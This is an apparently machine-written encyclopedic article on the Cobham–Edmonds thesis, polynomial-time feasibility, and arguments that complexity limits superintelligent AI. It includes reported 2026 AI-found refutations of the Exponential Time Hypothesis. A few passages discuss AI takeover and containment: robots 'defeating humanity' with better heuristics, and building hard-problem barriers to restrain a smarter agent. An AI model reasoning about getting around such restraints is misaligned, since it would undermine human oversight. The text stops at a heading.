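# The Cobham–Edmonds thesis and limits on what superintelligent agents can compute

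## What Cobham and Edmonds proposed, and why polynomial time

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is the claim that the feasibly solvable problems are those solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The mathematicians Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed a version of it in separate 1965 papers. It belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources are needed to solve problems. Logicians in the 1930s had worked out which problems a machine can solve given unlimited time, and the thesis concerns which of those a machine can solve in practice.

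Theoretical computer scientists now widely accept the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. Others have since used it to argue that even a superintelligent agent, one that far exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks but runs on finite physical resources, would face problems it cannot solve. The strength of that argument depends on what the thesis says and how well supported it is.

### Problems, sizes and growth

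In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions. "Given a whole number, is it prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. The size of an instance, written n, is roughly the number of symbols it takes to write it down, so the size of a number is its count of digits, not its value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, a binary numeral of 60 digits already denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so a method that counts up to its input would take far too long even on inputs that fit on one line.

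The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes on the hardest input of size n (the worst case), considered as n increases without limit (the asymptotic view). Polynomial time means at most a constant times n^c steps, for some fixed c. Exponential time means growth like 2^n. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n^3 steps finishes in a millisecond when n = 100, while one that needs 2^n steps runs for about 4 × 10^13 years, or about three thousand times the age of the universe. Raising n to 101 increases the first running time by 3 per cent and doubles the second.

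P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of true/false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". If someone supplies a choice that works, a computer can confirm it in one pass down the list. Finding one by trying every choice could take up to 2^n checks for n variables. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, because every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

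Everything in P is in NP, but nobody has settled whether the two classes are the same. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume they differ. The logician Kurt Gödel raised a form of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Searching for a proof of n symbols by trying every string takes about 2^n attempts. Gödel asked whether a machine could do it in a number of steps proportional to n or n^2, and remarked that such a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The letter was not rediscovered until the 1980s, long after Cobham and Edmonds had independently drawn the distinction between polynomial and exponential time.

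### Edmonds's "good" algorithm

Edmonds came to the idea through a problem about pairing. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, as when a teacher pairs pupils who are willing to work together. The problem is to find a matching with as many edges as possible. Trying every set of edges works, but each additional edge doubles the number of sets.

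Edmonds, in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965), found a much faster way. The method starts from any matching and looks for a path between two unmatched vertices whose edges lie alternately outside and inside the matching. Swapping the edges along such a path enlarges the matching by one, and Claude Berge had proved that a matching with no such path is as large as possible. Berge had also proposed searching for these paths, but a search that backtracks can still take exponential time. Edmonds's advance was to shrink certain loops of odd length, which he called blossoms, to single vertices, search the smaller graph, and then expand the loops.

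He then bounded the number of steps the algorithm takes. On a graph with n vertices, it grows at most n trees of paths. Each tree branches at most n times, each branching may force a retracing through at most n places, and the labelling at each place takes at most a number of steps proportional to n. The total is therefore at most of order n^4. For a hundred vertices, that is about a hundred million steps, or a tenth of a second on the machine above.

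Edmonds included a "Digression" in his paper to explain why his result should count as a mathematical result, given that an obvious finite procedure already existed. He argued that an algorithm whose difficulty grows "only algebraically" with the size of the graph differs in kind from one whose difficulty grows exponentially, and he suggested calling the first kind "good". For practical purposes, he thought, that difference often matters more than the one between finite and infinite. He chose the asymptotic measure because nobody can rig it by making an algorithm artificially difficult on small inputs.

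He was also less strict about the criterion than many who later adopted it. He called it rough because the problems people actually pose are limited in size, and he warned against letting any rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms that fail it or whose status is unknown. His example was the simplex method for linear programming (maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints), whose order of difficulty was then unknown.

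### Cobham's axioms

Cobham presented his paper, "The intrinsic computational difficulty of functions", in Jerusalem in September 1964 and published it the next year. He starts by asking whether it is harder to multiply than to add. In a Turing Award lecture, the complexity theorist Stephen Cook (1983) drew attention to the word "intrinsic" in the title. Cobham wanted a theory of difficulty that did not depend on any machine. He singled out the functions computable in time polynomial in the length of the input, and called this class L.

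Addition and multiplication are in L, but Cobham suspected that the function taking n to the nth prime is not. Cook recorded this guess in his course notes of January 1967, *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions*, which were published fifty years later (Cook 2017). Testing whether a given number is prime is a different problem, for which a polynomial-time algorithm was published in 2004. The notes also contain what may be the first comparison of P and NP in print. Cook thought that machines allowed to guess are probably more powerful, and added that "this may be difficult to prove".

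Cobham then described the class without mentioning machines or running times. He listed some plainly easy functions and some ways of building new easy functions from old ones, and defined the class as all the functions obtained this way. Aaronson restates the axioms as follows, where |x| is the number of binary digits of x.

1. Every constant function is efficiently computable, and so is every function that is nonzero at only finitely many inputs.
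2. If f(x) and g(x) are efficiently computable, so is the pair of them, packed into one number by a standard code.
3. If f(x) and g(x) are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)).
4. These functions are efficiently computable: x + y, x × y, the length |x|, the two functions that unpack a pair, the function that reads the ith bit of x, the function that flips that bit, and 2^(|x|^2), known as the smash function.
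5. Suppose f is efficiently computable and never lengthens its input, so that |f(x)| ≤ |x| for every x. Then the function g given by g(x, 1) = x and, for k > 1, g(x, k) = f(g(x, k/2)), with k/2 rounded down, is efficiently computable too. This is bounded recursion.

The fifth axiom matters most because it supplies a loop. Unwinding g(x, 8) gives f(g(x, 4)), then f(f(g(x, 2))), then f(f(f(x))), so f is applied three times. In general, g(x, k) applies f about log k times, one fewer than the number of binary digits in k, so a long loop requires a k with many digits.

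If x has n digits, the smash function gives 2^(|x|^2), which has n^2 + 1 digits, and using that number as k runs the loop n^2 times. Applying the smash function to its own output gives a number with roughly n^4 digits, a third application gives n^8, and enough applications exceed any fixed power of n. If x encodes a computer's memory, padded with enough blank space (which the smash function also supplies), and f carries out one step of the computer's program by reading and flipping bits, then the loop can simulate any polynomial-time computation.

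Exponentiation is deliberately left out of the fourth axiom. If x and y have n digits each, x^y can have around n × 2^n digits, which would take exponential time just to write down. Using such a number as k would also make the loop run for exponentially many rounds. The condition |f(x)| ≤ |x| prevents another kind of exponential growth, since squaring doubles the length of a number and n squarings in a row multiply it by 2^n.

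By the characterization theorem, FP is the smallest class that satisfies all five axioms. FP is the class of functions that a standard computer can compute in polynomial time, the counterpart of P for functions whose answers are numbers rather than yes or no. The proof is not hard. The simulation just described shows that every function in FP can be built from the axioms. Conversely, every function built from the axioms is in FP, because the loop runs for a polynomial number of rounds on data that cannot grow.

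Aaronson raises the obvious objection that the axioms already build in polynomial time. The smash function seems chosen to produce polynomials and nothing bigger, and the length condition in the fifth axiom seems chosen for the same purpose. Two later results address this objection by using neither.

Leivant, in *A Foundational Delineation of Computational Feasibility* (1991), started from the view that the infinite collection of numbers is always growing and never complete. On this view, a definition of a set should not appeal to what lies outside some collection, or to a survey of every number, since either would treat the collection as finished. Leivant wrote this restriction into a system of logic and proved that the functions computed by programs provably correct in that system are exactly the polynomial-time ones. The restriction excludes exponentiation without an explicit ban because,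 on Leivant's analysis, terms that use it make sense only to someone who accepts infinite sets as completed wholes.

Bellantoni and Cook, in *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions* (1992), turned the idea into a rule about loops. Each function has two kinds of input, normal and safe. A normal input may control how long a loop runs. A value that a loop is still computing may go only into a safe position, where later steps can use it as data but cannot loop on it. For example, a function that joins two strings end to end by looping along the first takes the first as a normal input and the second as a safe one. Repeatedly adding a fixed string w to a growing result is allowed, because the result stays in the safe position, and it multiplies lengths. Repeatedly joining the result to itself would make its length grow exponentially, but the rule forbids this because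 the result would also be in the normal position. Bellantoni and Cook proved that the functions built this way with only normal inputs are the polynomial-time functions. Their rules contain no smash function and no limit on length.

So the charge of smuggling fails. Aaronson describes polynomial time as "a wide target in conceptual space", one that people hit while aiming at purely logical things. That is good evidence that the class is natural, but it does not show that the problems in it are the feasible ones. An elegant definition of the class gives no reason to think that n^1000 steps are feasible.

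### Combining algorithms and changing machines

The usual case for the thesis rests on two more practical properties, both of which Cobham noticed. The first is closure. Programmers build algorithms out of other algorithms, and we expect a feasible procedure that calls another feasible procedure to be feasible too. A limit of n^2 steps would not guarantee this, because a routine that calls an n^2 routine at each of its own n^2 steps takes n^4 steps. A polynomial limit does, because adding, multiplying or nesting polynomials gives another polynomial. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, cite the result that FP is the smallest class that contains the functions computable in quadratic time and is closed under these ways of combining algorithms.

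Closure supports only half of the thesis, that everything in P is feasible. Anyone who grants that quadratic time is feasible, and that feasible procedures combine into feasible procedures, has to accept all of P. Closure doesn't support the other half, that nothing outside P is feasible. Running times such as n^(log n) grow faster than every polynomial but far slower than 2^n, and the quasi-polynomial class they belong to is closed under the same operations. An argument that some problem is beyond an agent's reach needs this second half of the thesis.

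The second property is independence from the machine. The number of steps a problem takes varies with the design of the computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes. It takes about n steps to decide whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards if it has several tapes, and about n^2 if it has one. But a machine with one tape can simulate a machine with several by at most squaring the number of steps, and a machine with several tapes can simulate a model of an ordinary present-day computer, with memory it can address directly, by at most cubing it. A polynomial squared or cubed is still a polynomial, so P contains the same problems on all these machines, even though which problems take n^2 steps depends on the machine.

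The extended Church–Turing thesis is the general claim that all "reasonable" machines can simulate one another with polynomial overhead. The word "reasonable" excludes, for example, a machine that adds numbers of any length in a single step.

Quantum computers are the leading candidate for an exception, and the usual example is factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps. Recovering the factors from the product is much harder on an ordinary computer. The fastest method Aaronson cites takes around 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, and Ladha and colleagues, writing in July 2026, know of no polynomial-time method. Peter Shor showed in the 1990s that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. Quantum computers remain only a candidate exception because no one has proved that factoring lies outside P.

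Specialists disagree about what quantum computing means for the extended thesis. Leonid Levin takes the thesis as a reason to think that nobody can build a working quantum computer, while Gil Kalai starts from the physical obstacles to building one and takes them as support for the thesis. Aaronson considers it a merit of the distinction between polynomial and exponential time that it reflects a change as large as the one from classical to quantum machines. If large quantum computers do work, the natural repair is to restate the thesis in terms of quantum machines. The restated thesis would not obviously make 3-SAT tractable, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete. The NP Hardness Assumption is a separate proposal that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

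### Why it is a thesis and not a theorem

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis cannot be proved, because one side of it is an informal idea. The same is true of the Church–Turing thesis, on which it is modelled. The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute exactly what a person could work out by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. People believe it for two main reasons. First, several definitions of computability, written independently in the 1930s, turned out to define the same functions. Second, Alan Turing analysed how a human clerk calculates and argued that a Turing machine can carry out every such procedure. In his analysis, the clerk looks at a few symbols, writes a few, and changes to one of a limited number of states of mind.

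The Cobham–Edmonds thesis has weaker support than Church's thesis in two ways. Machine models agree on running time only up to a polynomial, and only after the unreasonable models are excluded. "Feasible" is also a looser word than "computable". Ladha and colleagues observe that specialists in property testing, a branch of algorithm design, regard even reading the whole input as infeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis is less well established than Church's mainly because P versus NP is open. If P equals NP, then P contains 3-SAT and thousands of other problems that look intractable, and the boundary of P is not where the thesis's defenders suppose.

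Ladha and colleagues object that most arguments for the thesis show only that P is a useful assumption, not that "feasible" must mean P. They try to adapt the strongest arguments for the Church–Turing thesis to show that it must.

The first is Turing's analysis of a clerk, with the clerk limited to a feasible amount of paper and a feasible number of steps. The analysis still works, and it yields a Turing machine that runs for a feasible number of steps, but it does not show that this number is a polynomial in n.

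The second adapts an argument about mechanical devices by Turing's student Robin Gandy, which relies on limits to how densely a device can pack information and how fast signals can travel. Ladha and colleagues show that if a device of feasible size runs for f(n) steps, a Turing machine can simulate it in about f(n)^2 steps. To call the simulation feasible, they have to assume that the square of a feasible bound is also feasible, and they say they cannot justify this. Even if the assumption is granted, it does not follow that the feasible problems are exactly those in P, because quasi-polynomial bounds are also closed under squaring.

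The third argument follows the philosopher Saul Kripke, who treated computation as a kind of deduction. Its feasible version needs a formal system that captures feasible mathematical reasoning. The best candidate is Cook's theory PV, but its function symbols, based on Cobham's characterization, stand for exactly the polynomial-time functions, so using it would assume the conclusion. Without that assumption, the argument leads only to some system of restricted arithmetic and does not determine which one.

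They then argue that there is a reason for this failure. If someone found an argument as convincing as Turing's that feasible computation is exactly P, the same argument should work for a clerk who can toss a coin and is allowed a small chance of error. In that case it should yield BPP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with random choices and a small chance of error. The argument would then have to settle whether the coin lets the clerk solve anything new, that is, whether P equals BPP. That problem has been open since the 1970s, and philosophical analysis is unlikely to settle it in passing. They conclude that P may be the right target but that nobody can at present show it must be.

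A defender of P could resist the argument by stipulating that feasible procedures toss no coins, but the stipulation would need a reason, and Ladha and colleagues see no obvious one. This may matter little for coins, because most computer scientists now expect P and BPP to be equal. The same dilemma arises for quantum machines, where factoring gives some reason to expect the quantum and classical classes to differ.

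## The argument that complexity limits a superintelligent agent

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis classifies problems regardless of who is trying to solve them. If it is right, it should apply to an agent far cleverer than any person, and several writers have argued that it does. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives the most careful version of the ideas they need. Aaronson asks there whether machines can match people but does not discuss superintelligence; later writers extended the ideas to it.

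### Why a limit on minds has to be a limit on resources

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. People usually decide quickly, so a finite conversation is always enough. Aaronson generously allows 10^20 bits. A hypothetical table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each one, what a particular person would say next. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass the test. The table would have about 2^(10^20) entries and would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, and a machine can in principle compute anything that a finite table contains.

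Anyone who thinks that no machine could pass the Turing Test must therefore argue that one would need too much time, too much memory or too long a program. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and sees little hope of proving it, since nobody has proved even that P and NP differ. The same reasoning applies above the human level. For any finite set of tasks, some enormous table gives a perfect response to each, so only the resources an agent would need can separate a possible superintelligence from an impossible one.

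Aaronson also uses complexity to explain why people don't know everything that follows from what they know. Formal models of knowledge usually assume that they do, an assumption called logical omniscience. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 (it is 40^2 − 3^2), but few can readily give the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. On Aaronson's account, knowing such an answer means having a fast method for answering a whole family of similar questions. People have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. Similarly, an agent could know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

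Aaronson himself raises a difficulty with this argument, which is that a single question belongs to many families of questions. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a family that people find very hard, deciding whether a large number is composite, and also to a trivial one, deciding whether a large number ending in 0 is composite. Someone who notices the last digit can answer at once. An agent that was unusually good at noticing such things would find many questions easy that look hard to everyone else, even when the wider family is hard.

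### The NP Hardness Assumption

A superintelligent agent might also build computers unlike ours. The NP Hardness Assumption is meant to cover those too, since it rules out any physical means of solving NP-complete problems in polynomial time. It implies that P and NP differ but is stronger, because it applies to randomised computers, quantum computers and any other computer the laws of physics allow.

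Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) defends the assumption by examining devices that people have proposed for getting around it, including soap films. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP). According to computer-science folklore, soapy water between two glass plates will settle into that network if pegs mark the points. Aaronson tried this with three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more pegs it did worse, and sometimes it failed to connect them all. The film can settle into an arrangement that no small change improves, just as a rock can rest in a crevice halfway up a mountain.

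Quantum computers are a more serious candidate. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1994 that a quantum computer searching 2^n possibilities needs about 2^(n/2) steps if it does nothing but test candidates. That only doubles the n it can search in a given number of steps. A quantum algorithm that exploited the structure of an NP-complete problem might do better, and nobody has ruled one out.

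Travel into the past would break the assumption that no physical computer can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Suppose a computer in a time loop receives a candidate solution, sends it back in time if it works, and sends back the next candidate on the list if it doesn't. The candidate it sends must match the one it received, so if any solution exists, the only consistent history is one in which the computer receives a correct solution. Aaronson counts this as a reason to doubt that such loops exist. He would like physicists to treat the hardness of NP-complete problems much as they treat the impossibility of signalling faster than light.

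He offers a finite version for critics who say that asymptotic claims have no bearing on physical reality. He conjectures that no physical procedure can decide in general whether a graph with 10^8 vertices contains 10^7 vertices that are all joined to one another, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right, in less than 10^80 seconds. (The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.) The evidence for this conjecture is that clever proposals to do better keep failing for physical reasons that were not obvious beforehand. This is respectable evidence, but people made all of those proposals, and a superintelligent agent might think of others.

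### Naam's argument about self-improvement

In early 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts about superintelligence on fellow novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He used complexity to argue against the idea that an AI could redesign itself, use its greater intelligence to do so again, and become godlike almost at once. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes the posts at length. Naam's main point is that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the subject is still hard, and even its fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. If designing a mind is like that, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent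 as intelligent as itself.

Gwern replies that this cannot be right, because the AI could copy itself and so produce a successor 100 per cent as intelligent with almost no effort. The arithmetic is also wrong. Suppose that the work of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a team of intelligence 1 can design an AI of intelligence 2 in a year. The AI does twice as much work in a year as the team did, so it can design a successor √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as itself. The figure of 70 per cent is 1/√2, which comes from dividing by √2 instead of multiplying by it.

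The corrected model still supports part of Naam's argument. Intelligence rises over successive generations from 2 to 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and levels off at 4. If difficulty grows like e^x, one of the cases in Naam's second post, intelligence levels off at about 3.15. Each generation is twice as intelligent as the last only when difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's, got the same pattern from a spreadsheet, and Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

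One of Gwern's two answers to this is that an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to increase forever. The statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea, never required this, and wherever the process stops, it stops above the human level. In the corrected model it stops at four times the ability of the entire founding team. Naam might not object to that. Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* reports that he objected to the word "singularity" because it implies a jump from a finite value to infinity, and that he said smarter-than-human AI would be "very cool".

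Gwern's other reply is that the model keeps the amount of computing fixed, whereas a capable agent would get more. This reply is strong if difficulty grows polynomially but weak if it grows exponentially. If solving a problem of size n takes n^2 steps, a millionfold increase in computing multiplies the largest solvable n by 1,000. If it takes 2^n steps, the same increase adds about 20 to n. In the quadratic version of Naam's model, doubling the hardware for each generation restores steady doubling of intelligence, to 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the exponential version, going from 4 to 8 takes about 55 times as much work as reaching 4, and going from 8 to 16 takes about 3,000 times as much as reaching 8.

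Nobody knows whether the difficulty of increasing intelligence grows exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so there is no n for the difficulty to depend on, and Gwern fairly complains that it is unclear what quantities Naam's equation relates. Naam says only that exponential difficulty is not at all unlikely. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) casts doubt on a runaway without using complexity theory, by disputing the growth assumptions behind it.

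### From harder problems to smaller consequences

Gwern also reconstructs a more ambitious argument, whose conclusion is that AI as a whole will change little. It generalises from Naam and from the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had argued that mathematicians need not fear for their jobs because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-complete problems. Gwern's examples include planning routes, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go.
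2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others do.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

It follows that a single AI makes little difference. If many small effects add up to a small total, then all AIs together make little difference too. Gwern accepts that the reasoning is valid but considers each of the five premises questionable or false. One objection to the first is that real tasks are often easier than the worst case and often need only a good answer, not the best one. Even if the tasks are hard, the argument still needs a link between the size of the problems an agent can solve and its effect on the world, and complexity theory doesn't provide one.

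Chess is a good test because its hardness is not a conjecture. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that some problems solvable in exponential time are not solvable in polynomial time. The proof resembles Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every other program halts. If a polynomial-time machine could always do the work of an exponential-time one, it would be possible to build a machine that predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite one, which is a contradiction. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein later showed that chess on an n × n board is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Perfect play on such boards therefore provably needs exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. (The proof needs games of unlimited length. If the number of moves may not exceed some polynomial in n, the hardness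 is again only conjectured.)

On the ordinary board, n is fixed at 8, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But Aaronson suggests that perfect play there might take 10^60 steps, or about 3 × 10^43 years at a billion steps a second, which puts it out of reach in practice. Chess programs still beat every human player without playing perfectly. Gwern makes the same point against Myhrvold, who mentions chess and Go as games that machines already play at a superhuman level. Both games are hard in the same sense that was supposed to stop machines from overtaking people in mathematics.

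Chess also shows how small advantages add up. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at about 2882. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 a game under the standard rating formula. If no games were drawn, 0.94 would be its chance of winning each game, and it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. A draw counts as half a win, so the real figure would depend on how many games were drawn. Gwern gives other examples, such as an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent a year, and a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes when its profit margin is a few per cent. An edge of 1 per cent a year compounds to 64 per cent over fifty years.

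Gwern's larger example is brains. A mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so the returns to extra neurons were apparently diminishing, yet the step to humans produced a species that remade the planet. The comparison is loose, because neuron count is a poor measure of problem-solving and much of human power comes from accumulated culture. But it counts against the fourth and fifth premises, according to which diminishing returns in ability must mean small effects.

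Another weakness in the step from one AI to many is that software is easy to copy. A human Go champion takes more than fifteen years to train and is one of millions of potential champions, whereas another copy of a Go program needs only another computer. Gwern argues that millions of AIs with merely human abilities would transform society even if none of them ever solved a larger instance of any problem.

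In support, Gwern quotes a remark from Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017). Aaronson writes that robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would need only imperfect heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. He adds that a proof of P = NP would not guarantee a robot uprising either, since the question covers only tasks whose results a computer can check quickly.

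All of this works best where success means doing better than somebody else. An agent needs only a modest advantage over Magnus Carlsen to beat him at chess. The same advantage would be almost no help in finding out whether White can force a win, because a rival's mistakes don't make that problem any easier.

### What more intelligence cannot change

The argument's defenders are strongest when the standard is fixed. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investment firm's site, makes their case most directly. It objects that discussions of superintelligence usually grant the machine godlike powers of computation and argue only about whether it could act on the physical world. Complexity theory classifies a problem by every possible method of solving it, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so if no fast method exists, a cleverer agent cannot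 find one. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) likewise applies the theory's limits to all systems that solve problems, "machines and minds" alike, on the grounds that all of them use time and space.

If P and NP differ, and the agent is a physical system covered by the NP Hardness Assumption, then it cannot solve every instance of 3-SAT in polynomial time, and greater intelligence will not move the problem into P. Ordinary computers also cannot achieve perfect play on n × n boards in polynomial time, and that result needs no assumption. The Pebblebed essay overstates the case when it describes hardness as a matter of settled theorems, because the hardness of NP-complete problems rests on a conjecture, as the author concedes elsewhere. A problem's class does not depend on what anyone believes, but people can be wrong about which class it is in or how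 fast the best algorithm runs, as several refutations in 2026 showed.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a paper drawn from his 2015 book, that if P and NP differ, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and any improvement in those solutions will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". He adds that earlier solutions may help little, because for some hard problems, adapting a known solution to a slightly changed instance is provably as difficult as starting again.

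The claim about hardware does not follow, as the pigeonhole principle shows. The principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Aaronson points out that when someone writes this as a list of true/false conditions, with n at 1,000 say, standard satisfiability programs try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. A person sees at once why every arrangement must fail. This gain on an NP-complete problem comes entirely from understanding the problem, not from hardware, though it does not make satisfiability easier in general.

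Yampolskiy also offers a proof that a program cannot deliberately make itself more capable. If a program rewrites itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, then the rewriting was part of a solution, and the program could solve the problem all along. This is true if time doesn't matter. But a program that spends a year finding a fast method, then solves each instance in a second, has gained a great deal. The proof leaves out running time, and Aaronson's lookup table shows that an argument about the limits of minds has to include running time and other resources.

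The Pebblebed author is reassured by the thought that hard problems will limit an AI just as they limit humans. Gwern agrees that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent but thinks complexity theory shows nothing more. Humans face the same limits, which did not protect other species from humans. The Pebblebed author's more practical suggestion is to build barriers out of hard problems deliberately, as cryptographers do. Such a barrier would restrain an agent far more intelligent than its builders, if the problem really is hard and the agent has no way around it.

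## Constants, exponents and the hardness assumptions refuted in 2026

A barrier of this kind works only if the problem is hard at the sizes the agent will meet, and an asymptotic bound does not guarantee that it is hard at any particular size. An algorithm that takes 10^100 × n steps runs in polynomial time, but nobody could finish running it. Conversely, a lookup table could make every input of up to a thousand symbols easy without changing the asymptotic running time.

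A polynomial algorithm can therefore be less practical than an exponential one. Aaronson compares a polynomial algorithm that takes n^10000 steps with an exponential one that takes 1.0000001^n. The exponential algorithm takes fewer steps for every n from 2 up to about 2.9 × 10^12. At a billion steps a second, it would take about three hours on an input of 300 million symbols. The polynomial algorithm would need 2^10000 steps, a number with more than 3,000 digits, on an input of only two symbols.

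The usual reply is that such algorithms rarely turn up in practice. Polynomial algorithms for problems people care about mostly have small exponents, like Edmonds's n^4 algorithm for matching, and exponential ones mostly become too slow even on modest inputs. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, lists about 1.307^n as the best proven running time for 3-SAT in August 2026. Ignoring smaller factors, a computer doing a billion steps per second would need seven minutes for 100 variables and nearly six million years for 200.

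This reply describes a pattern without explaining it. Large exponents do exist, since the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems can be solved in n^10000 steps but not in n^9999. Natural problems may avoid them, or the pattern may reflect human programmers more than the problems, because people design algorithms they can understand, with a few nested loops. In the second case, the pattern would not limit a superintelligent agent. Some of the algorithms that AI models found in 2026 are strange enough to make that explanation plausible. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post of October 2026, Aaronson mentions one for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that takes n (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps instead of the usual n log n, though he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

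### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT might need only slightly more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a much stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that there is a fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Some algorithms were already faster than trying all 2^n assignments. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, by the consultant John D. Cook (2026), mentions one from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps, and later work reduced the base to 1.307. Under ETH, such improvements could not bring the base arbitrarily close to 1.

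The strong form, SETH, concerned k-SAT, in which each condition has at most k variables. It held that no fixed saving in the exponent of 2^n works for every k, so when conditions are long enough, trying every choice is close to the fastest possible method. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies that P and NP differ.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and therefore SETH. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026). For any fixed k, the algorithm solves k-SAT and counts the solutions in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, times a polynomial in the number of variables and conditions. Ignoring the constant hidden by the O and the small log log n factor, this is roughly 2^(n/√log n). The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as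 n grows, whereas ETH implies that the fraction never falls below some positive constant.

Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), followed almost at once. It presents an algorithm that uses no random choices and also counts solutions. (The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually drops below any fixed positive multiple of n.) An internal Claude model found the core of the result on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model on the presentation.

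Both laboratories also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean check establishes only the exact statement entered, so a person still has to confirm that it is the right one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien confirmed that the statement in OpenAI's Lean proof is correct. Its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, but still enough to refute ETH.

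Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an 18-page proof that needs little background. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but describe the main ideas as their own. Kintali's version uses sparsification, which replaces a formula with a limited number of formulas that have few conditions each. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed sparsification in the work that made ETH useful.

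Kintali proves that for any ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in at most C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn) steps. Here n is the number of variables, m is the number of conditions, and C and c are constants that depend on ε. If ε is about 1.44 × 10^-7, then 2^(εn) is 1.0000001^n, so an NP-complete problem now has an algorithm with the growth rate in Aaronson's example. The algorithm would handle millions of variables if C and c were small, but the theorem doesn't limit their size.

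### Why nothing became easier to solve

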